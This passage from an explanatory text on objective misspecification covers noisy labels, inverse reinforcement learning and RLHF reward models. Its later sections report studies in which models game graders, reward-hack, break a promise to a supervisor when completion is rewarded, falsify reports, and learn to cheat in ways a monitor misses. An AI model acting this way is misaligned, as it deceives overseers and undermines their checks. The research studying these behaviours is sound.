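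*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) applies the same idea within ERM by constructing a corrected loss whose average over the label errors equals the loss on the true label. With the rates above and zero-one loss, predicting "sick" gets a corrected loss of −0.27 if the record shows a diagnosis and 1.07 if it doesn't. For a patient who is sick, these average to 0.8 × (−0.27) + 0.2 × 1.07, which is zero, the loss for a correct prediction.

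If both kinds of error are equally common, no correction is necessary because the ranking of predictors stays the same. With a flip rate of 20%, a predictor's expected error on the recorded labels is 0.2 plus 0.6 times its true error. Differences between predictors therefore shrink by 40%, and a developer needs almost three times as many examples to detect them.

In the simplest favourable case, a numerical label such as cost equals the true outcome plus independent noise with a mean of zero. The expected label then equals the expected true outcome for every combination of inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding inputs generally improves predictions of the true outcome when the label differs from it only by independent additive noise.

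The cost label had no such error model. Its error differed by race among equally sick patients, and nobody had specified by how much. Suppose half of the patients in each of two groups are sick, but the records miss 20% of the sick patients in one group and 40% in the other, with no mistaken diagnoses. The recorded rates are then 40% and 30%. A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true rate of 50% for each group. But the records are also consistent with a 20% error rate in both groups, and a developer who assumed that would estimate 50% and 37.5% and wrongly conclude that the second group was healthier.

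The manufacturer could have added a fixed amount to each Black patient's predicted cost, but the amount depends on how one measures health. Holding constant the number of conditions gives $1,801, while holding constant the particular conditions gives $1,144. Calculating either figure requires health data, which a developer could use as the label instead.

### Predictions for a different population

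Theorems about domain shift cover predictors trained on one population and used on another. In one example from the playbook, a health organization wanted to find people with high blood sugar, but many patients had never been tested. It trained a predictor on the tested patients and applied it to the rest.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), bound the error on the new population. Take any two predictors in the hypothesis class and compare how often they disagree with each other among tested and untested patients. Let d be the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of predictors. Let λ be the lowest combined error, on tested plus untested patients, that any single predictor in the class can achieve. Then, apart from sampling error,

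error on untested patients ≤ error on tested patients + d + λ

To prove this, let h be the predictor that achieves λ. Among untested patients, the error rate of the trained predictor f is at most the error rate of h plus the rate at which f and h disagree. This disagreement rate is at most d higher than among tested patients, where it is at most the error rate of f plus that of h. The error rates of h among tested and untested patients add up to λ.

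If f is wrong for 10% of tested patients, d is 5 points, and λ is 4 points, then the error on untested patients is at most 19%. The organization can estimate d from patient records without new blood tests, but not λ, which depends on the untested patients' blood sugar. Unless somebody measures their blood sugar, the organization has to assume that one predictor can work well for both groups. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, which would provide some of the missing labels.

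The theorem also applies to two labels for the same patients. Here d is zero, and λ is at least the share of patients for whom the labels disagree. Suppose one label marks the costliest 3% of patients and the other marks the sickest 3%, and only a quarter of each group is also in the other. The labels then disagree for 4.5% of all patients. A perfect predictor of the cost label would be wrong about the illness label for those 4.5%, which is worse than the 3% error from selecting nobody. The theorem still holds because λ is at least 4.5%, but a hospital that records only costs cannot calculate λ.

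## Inferring a procrastinator's preferences from behaviour

The developers of the hospital's score had a label to predict, although it was the wrong one. For many goals nobody has recorded a label, so developers try to infer what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour with a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

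Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how wants turn into actions. A common choice is noisy rationality, which assumes that a person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the total reward she can expect after that action, and β sets how reliably she picks the best one. An analyst can then look for the rewards that make the observed actions most likely, which is again ERM.

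An analyst who only wants to imitate a person can use any inferred rewards that lead to the same behaviour, but if another system is going to pursue those rewards on the person's behalf, they need to be the person's own.

### Alice's nine days

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. Finishing gives her a reward r, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth. An observer who knows the utility of working wants to infer r.

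A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only adds to the penalty. An observer who assumes rationality therefore takes each day of waiting as evidence that r is less than 1.

But Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, who gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k = 1, r = 2.6 and the reward arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37. So she plans to work tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation and postpones the work again. On day nine she can no longer postpone it, so she works because 0.30 is better than nothing.

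Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two behavioural models. In one, she was rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After Alice had waited six days, the first model led to high confidence that she did not care about the task, while the second never led to that conclusion. When she finished on the last day, the noise-only estimate of r jumped back to about its initial value.

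A simpler, cruder calculation shows where the jump comes from. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that Alice cares about the task (r = 2.6) or doesn't (r = 0), and equally likely that she is perfectly rational or decides by flipping a coin each day. If she is rational, she works on day one if she cares and never works if she doesn't. If she flips a coin, she waits six days in a row with probability 1/64. After six days of waiting, the probability that she cares is therefore 1 in 66. When she works on day nine, the observer can rule out both rational cases, so she must be flipping a coin. Her actions then don't depend on whether she cares, so the probability that she does returns to 50%.

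We now add a third, equally likely kind of person, the procrastinator, who finishes on the last day if she cares and never finishes if she doesn't.

| What Alice has done | Probability that she cares, noise only | Probability that she cares, procrastinators allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Waited 1 day | 25% | 38% |
| Waited 6 days | 1.5% | 34% |
| Waited 8 days | 0.4% | 33% |
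| Waited 8 days, then worked | 50% | 99.8% |

The last row of the noise-only column looks like a recovery, but the observer has only gone from a confident mistake to knowing nothing.

### From a wrong model to a wrong target

Suppose a scheduling assistant takes over Alice's calendar after day six and uses the noise-only estimate, which puts the expected reward for finishing at 1.5% of 2.6, or 0.04. The work has a reward of −1, so the assistant deletes the task and books something relaxing for day nine. This is the best plan under the reward the assistant was given, but Alice loses a net reward of 2.6 − 1 = 1.6.

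The mistake began as class misspecification, because the observer's model could not represent someone who cares about a task and still reliably puts it off. Fitting that model gives a pseudo-true parameter, the best-fitting of the wrong values. Once the assistant adopts that value as its objective, the mistake becomes target misspecification. In the accounting identity, the assistant's excess risk is zero, and the whole shortfall lies in the terms that compare the objective with the goal. A faster or more capable planner would still delete the task, and an audit of the assistant alone would find nothing wrong.

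Hyperbolic discounting is one of many ways this can happen. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer she wanted a walk. Similarly, an observer can infer that someone who keeps forgetting his passwords wants to reset them.

### Right on 99 days out of 100

A model can be badly wrong about what a person wants and still predict her behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days.

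A model that captured her goal perfectly would predict her behaviour correctly every day. But a model that captured the goal and wrongly predicted one day off each week would be right on about 86 days, and an analyst who chose between the models by error rate would choose the enjoyment model, which gets her values backwards. The models differ when circumstances change. If someone offers her a shortcut to the goal, the enjoyment model predicts that she will decline it and carry on.

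One objection is that the correct model should better predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but point to language modelling, where models built on grammatical tree structure had predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence. A more realistic model can therefore predict worse, but this example doesn't show how often that would happen with human plans, where the details may be more revealing.

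### Which mistakes the inferred rewards survive

In two papers, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate work out how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the rewards inferred from it are wrong too, assuming unlimited data. The earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses two standards of success. Under the first, the inferred rewards must give the same best policy as the true rewards, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Under the second, they must rank all policies in the same order as the true rewards do. The second standard is more demanding, but also more useful, because real systems rarely find the best policy.

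| Assumption about people | Mistakes that leave the best policy right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximizing reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

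The middle row is fairly encouraging because the observer would still identify the best policy even if a person erred 40% of the time regardless of the stakes, which doesn't fit the noisy rationality model. This guarantee doesn't cover Alice because her mistakes are systematic. She reliably waits on day one, when the best action is to work.

Under each of the three assumptions, a wrong discount rate or a wrong idea of what the person's actions lead to can make the inferred preferences wrong. This result required the inferred and true preferences to rank policies identically, and Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a similar ranking. A year later, they showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that it need not. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the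 two rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

Their explanation uses a traveller who can go straight to her destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the observer assumes that she values a reward one step away at 0.96 of its size, when the true figure is 0.95. Given any rewards that fit her behaviour, the observer could add 96 to the first leg of the detour and subtract 100 from the second. At the assumed rate these changes cancel, because 0.96 × 100 = 96, so the new rewards fit equally well. At the true rate the detour gains 96 − 95 = 1, which may be enough to make it look better than the direct route. With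 changes of 9,600 and 10,000, it would gain 100.

This is a worst case. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate does harm only if there are offsetting rewards a hundred times larger than the distortion they cause. An observer with good reason to rule out such rewards can therefore limit the damage. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true rewards.

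They also prove that nearly identical behaviour can come from nearly opposite rewards. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by the same amount chooses tea 49.75% of the time. The stakes in this example are small, but excluding small rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a reward function can be large in ways that never affect a choice.

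### A more optimistic theorem

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that a tiny error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the rewards. They consider it unlikely in practice, because their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. Under a further condition, they prove that

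average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence compares the person's actual behaviour with the behaviour the model predicts for the true rewards, averaged over the situations she encounters. The condition is that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward by at least c. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Halving the divergence then halves the bound, so work on better models of people is worthwhile.

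Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself when the discount rate is wrong. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed rate of 0.90 and a true rate of 0.89, their formula allows a divergence of up to 3.6. This is more than nine times the divergence between the 60% coin and the model that predicts 20%, so the guarantee is very weak here.

Hong and colleagues' experimental results look more encouraging than their bound. In one experiment, ten people played a game in which they tried to steer a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then blended it with a near-optimal player in different proportions to get behavioural models of varying accuracy. The more accurate the model, the smaller the error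 in the inferred position, with no sudden failures. But the pad's position is a single number between 0 and 1, so this experiment could not include the large offsetting rewards in the traveller example.

Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that two reward functions can have similar parameters yet rank policies in opposite orders. They also criticize Hong and colleagues for leaving the curvature condition largely unexamined, though Hong and colleagues do give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

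### When a correct model is not enough

Even an observer with the right model may be unable to identify a person's reward, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), treats this as separate from the problem discussed so far, in which the observer's model is wrong.

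In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the second problem for people who discount hyperbolically. In their example, someone buys a gym membership, planning to exercise, but then goes home instead. The middle column below gives the rewards in this example, with k = 1 and going home worth 0. The right-hand column describes an invented second person.

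| | Wants to exercise | Likes owning a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, seen at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total, buy and exercise | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total, buy and go home | −1 | 1 |

Both people buy the membership and skip the exercise. If their choices were noisy, even the frequency of their lapses would match. An assistant meant to serve their long-term interests should push one to exercise and leave the other alone, but it could not work out which is which from any amount of data on these choices. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps whenever the assistant plans with a discount function that differs from the person's over the first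 step.

The problem is worse if the observer doesn't know how the person makes decisions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Alice might be a perfect planner who most wants to wait eight days and work on the ninth. She might want nothing and act from habit. Or she might want the opposite of what she does and always choose the worst action for getting it.

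The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. A program that describes Alice's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three absurd explanations, so each is close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the rewards in any sensible explanation also gives another explanation that is about equally simple. They also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because human biases are irregular. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

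They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which say what counts as a mistake and cannot come from behaviour alone. The 99.8% in Alice's table depends on the assumption that her delay was a lapse in planning and not something she wanted. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them. Steinhardt and Evans's example is Bob, who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of circumstances, yet most people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it.

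### Richer models, and learning the biases

Even so, a better behavioural model can help a lot. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control, and tried to infer their rewards. Treating a biased person as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of bias at the wrong strength could still give better results than assuming noisy rationality.

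A correctly modelled bias could even reveal more about the rewards than rational behaviour would. If Alice were rational, for example, she would finish on day one for any r above 1, so the observer would learn only that r is above 1. As a discounter with k = 1, she never finishes if r is below 2, finishes on the last day if r is between 2 and 3, and finishes on the first day if r is above 3. In small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tried had this advantage for some setting, except one based on how people perceive gains and losses.

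The model's details have to be right, though. The calculation for Alice assumes that she never foresees her own delays. If she did, with the same r and k, she would finish on day three, because she would know that if she skipped that day, she would not do the work until day six.

Developers could try to learn the biases instead of specifying them by hand. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried this in a 2019 study, using demonstrations on similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. It is difficult because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, behaviour alone does not separate a bias from a preference. In his thesis, Skalse accepts that both psychology and machine learning can make behavioural models more accurate, but holds that the models will never realistically be free of error.

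### Asking Alice

The obvious alternative is to ask Alice whether she wants to finish the paper, much as developers of language models ask people to rate responses. Asking the two gym members a single question would probably be enough to distinguish between them.

But answers are also behaviour, and an observer needs some model of how they relate to what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, and that people often fail to see their own biases. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because errors in people's reports of their rewards could mislead the experimenters too. Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more weight to choices that people make after reflection, for example after taking their time, consulting experts or trying out the options. They consider turning this into a practical and safe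 algorithm still a challenge.

Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data. How much this helps depends on the behavioural model. Suppose that after six days of waiting Alice says she cares about the paper, and that someone who cares is nine times as likely to say so as someone who doesn't. Under the noise-only model, her statement raises the probability that she cares from 1.5% to 12%, and the assistant would still delete the task. If the model allows for procrastination, the same statement raises the probability from 34% to 82%.

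## Reward models and graders in language-model training

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the language model writes, which is far more than people can give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead ask people which responses they prefer, fit a reward model to these comparisons, and use it to score the responses. Training then moves the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly, including any that it scores highly by mistake.

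### A reward model in place of human judges

To measure the damage from this search, someone has to compare the reward model's scores with the judgements people would have made, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

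1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers set a tenth of the pairs aside for validation.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

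The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to train the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for 10 responses and 2.4 for 1,000. The gold score, measured from its starting value, follows

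best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and takes about 2.7 times that distance to fall back to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 responses and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still fitted well. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start, where it has an infinite slope.

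With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result, as we would expect if the problem was estimation error. Larger proxies also did better, and b fell smoothly as they grew. Gao and colleagues found no such clean pattern for the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they gave no explicit law for it.

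Because the gold score was the goal by construction and its labels contained no noise, the proxies could differ from it for only two reasons. They were trained on a finite number of comparisons, which causes estimation error, and a model with 3 million parameters may be unable to reproduce one with 6 billion, which causes approximation error. Optimization then made both errors matter more, because a low population risk on pairs like those in the training data guarantees little about the unusual responses that a long search finds.

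These were GPT-3 models, very weak by current standards, and Gao and colleagues themselves advised caution about extrapolating the curves to more capable systems.

### The penalty on departing from the base model

Noise alone doesn't easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score would be a shrunken version of the proxy score, as with the batting averages, so it would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Noise with heavy tails can behave differently, as theorems discussed later show. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

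The usual safeguard is RLHF's penalty on departing from the base model. For each response y, the developer subtracts

β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

from its reward, where π is the current policy and π₀ is the base policy. If training has made a response ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the deduction is 0.23. Averaged over the policy's responses, the deduction is β times the KL divergence. This is shrinkage toward the base model. The reward model learned from responses that the base model, or something close to it, had written, so its scores are most trustworthy for responses of that kind.

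A simple model shows what the penalty can achieve. Suppose the proxy scores of the base policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of a response with score s by exp(s/β), up to a constant. This moves the mean score to 1/β, leaves the variance at 1, and gives a KL divergence of 1/(2β²). Suppose also that responses with proxy score s have an average gold score of 0.5s − 0.05(s² − 1), so that very high proxy scores are misleading. The policy's average gold score is then 0.5/β − 0.05/β².

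| Penalty weight β | KL divergence | Mean proxy score | Mean gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

In terms of d, the gold score is 0.71d − 0.1d², which has the same form as the best-of-n curve. The penalty determines where on this curve training ends but doesn't raise the curve. A developer who sees only the proxy column can't tell that 0.2 is a much better choice than 0.1.

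Gao and colleagues found much the same in their reinforcement-learning runs. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they ran their other experiments without a penalty.

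The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall with methods such as DPO.

### Raters who want different things

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Such a mismatch can arise when people choose a response that only appears to be what they asked for. In an earlier project, a simulated robotic hand trained on human judgements learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

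Another mismatch arises even if every rater judges perfectly, because real comparisons come from many people rather than from a single, consistent judge like the gold model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, even with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such choices ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the other responses.

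Suppose a chatbot can give a short, medium or long answer. Sixty percent of raters rank the answers short, medium, long, from best to worst. The other 40% want detail and rank them medium, long, short.

| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

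The short answer beats each of the others head to head, but the medium answer has the highest Borda count because every rater prefers it to the long one. The fitted rewards imply that the medium answer beats the short one 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If the developer had left the long answer out of the comparisons, the short one would have come first. The order of two responses can therefore depend on a third that no rater ranks first.

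At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each response's reward is zero, so the response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda count. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent. Ranking the responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. This assumes that all pairs are equally common and that the reward model can assign any reward to any response.

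Voting theorists have known for centuries that the Borda count can fail to elect an option that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. The survey adds that the analogy to language-model training is limited because elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless responses and changes as developers collect data.

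A more flexible reward model could reproduce all three win rates in the table exactly, but it still wouldn't measure how much each rater cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth 20 to each of the rest. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is then 3.2 per user. If the information were worth only 2 to each low-income user, the average would be −0.4. In both cases, 80% of users choose the response without the grant, so no amount of this data can show which response has the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

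If the goal is average benefit, this is target misspecification in the accounting identity. Average benefit is itself a debatable goal. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. The Borda and average-benefit rankings also agree when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, which is a fairly broad case.

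Hidden context can also come from the developers. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on the combination doesn't see which question the rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

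| Training comparisons | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, they trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number, and then judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range. A response rated highly in half of the data and poorly in the other half has a wide range, so it does badly. Without this use of the bottom 1%, the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases.

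### Wrong graders and approval-seeking models

For coding and mathematics, developers can often do without raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic grader scores each attempt, for example by running tests on a program. This avoids averaging over raters who disagree, but the grader can still be a wrong target. For example, if ten tests check a program that should sort any list, and none of them uses an empty list, a program that crashes only on empty lists gets full marks. A model can learn to write such a program without representing a grader at all. Adding a test with an empty list would correct this flaw in the grader.

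A different problem can remain even when the tests are complete. One model might write correct programs because it has learned to do what the user asks, and another because it has learned to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both get full marks on every training task, so they have the same training loss and the same population risk. They behave differently when the second model predicts that it is not being tested, or that the grader is checking for something other than what the user asked for.

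Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this disposition reward-seeking. They distinguish it from reward hacking, which is getting reward by cheating. A model can hack out of narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any representation of how it is graded. A reward-seeker can behave impeccably as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

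A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But models don't always write such reasoning down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading.

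Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its grader and measure how its behaviour changes. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if a claim about the grader were true. They do this because a capable model might infer that it is being tested if the prompt simply stated the claim.

One belief isn't enough. If a model learns that graders like a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. So the researchers train two copies with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers style f and some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. In the other copy the preferences are swapped. Then

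grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the other authority prefers it)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified every time which authority the version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

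They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between other authorities changed little, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints just absorb documents better. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

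Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then received a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. Its 9% apparently depended on what the model thought would earn reward, even though it would look like a good result on an honesty test. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

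Training a model to reward-hack also increased the gap. For one coding feature, the average gap in gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points after another group trained the model this way. In Kimi K2.5, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 result shows that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but this may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect.

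### When reward-seeking should spread

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the rest. Such reasoning then appears in 11.8% of successful attempts. If each round of training made the model imitate its successes, and the success rates stayed fixed, the odds of this reasoning would rise by a fifth every round, and after 12 rounds it would appear in about half of all attempts. A trait that never appears can't spread this way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the same pattern in a toy scenario, where traits correlated with reward spread even though the reward function ignored them, and negatively correlated traits declined.

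Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. The framework worked in tests on different training pipelines and models.

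An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to arrive at the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. On any task, a model can use a skill specific to that task or work out what the grader checks. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Working out what a grader checks is useful almost everywhere, so with enough different tasks the practice adds up, and reward-seeking can become dominant even if it was rare at first. This requires reward-seeking to bring some advantage on average and to carry over at least as well as the task-specific skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that improving at one approach never helps with the other. A commenter adds that motives tied to a particular kind of task might be easier to learn, which would favour the task-specific skills.

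If this hypothesis is right, the standard remedy of varying the training tasks does not prevent reward-seeking in the way it prevents some other proxies, because the grader decides the reward in every task. For comparison, a well-known game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin around during training prevents this because running right no longer reliably reaches it.

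### Would better graders help?

Better graders help when the grader is the problem. In the gold-model experiment, larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline, and weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same validation loss held up equally well under optimization. Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of pausing optimization k times to collect new labels and retrain the reward model. If the constants stay the same each time, the gold score at distance d rises by bd log k, so four rounds add about 1.4bd. The new labels cover the policy's current responses, on which the old reward model had become unreliable.

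Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying a behaviour they had planted, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which proved harder to game. They also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep false alarms rare. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

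Adding a monitor that detects and penalizes cheating is riskier. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a model can learn from the penalty to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one kind of cheating and 10% of another, and a caught attempt receives no reward. The second kind is then rewarded nine times as often, so it becomes more common, and the monitor's detection rate falls during training.

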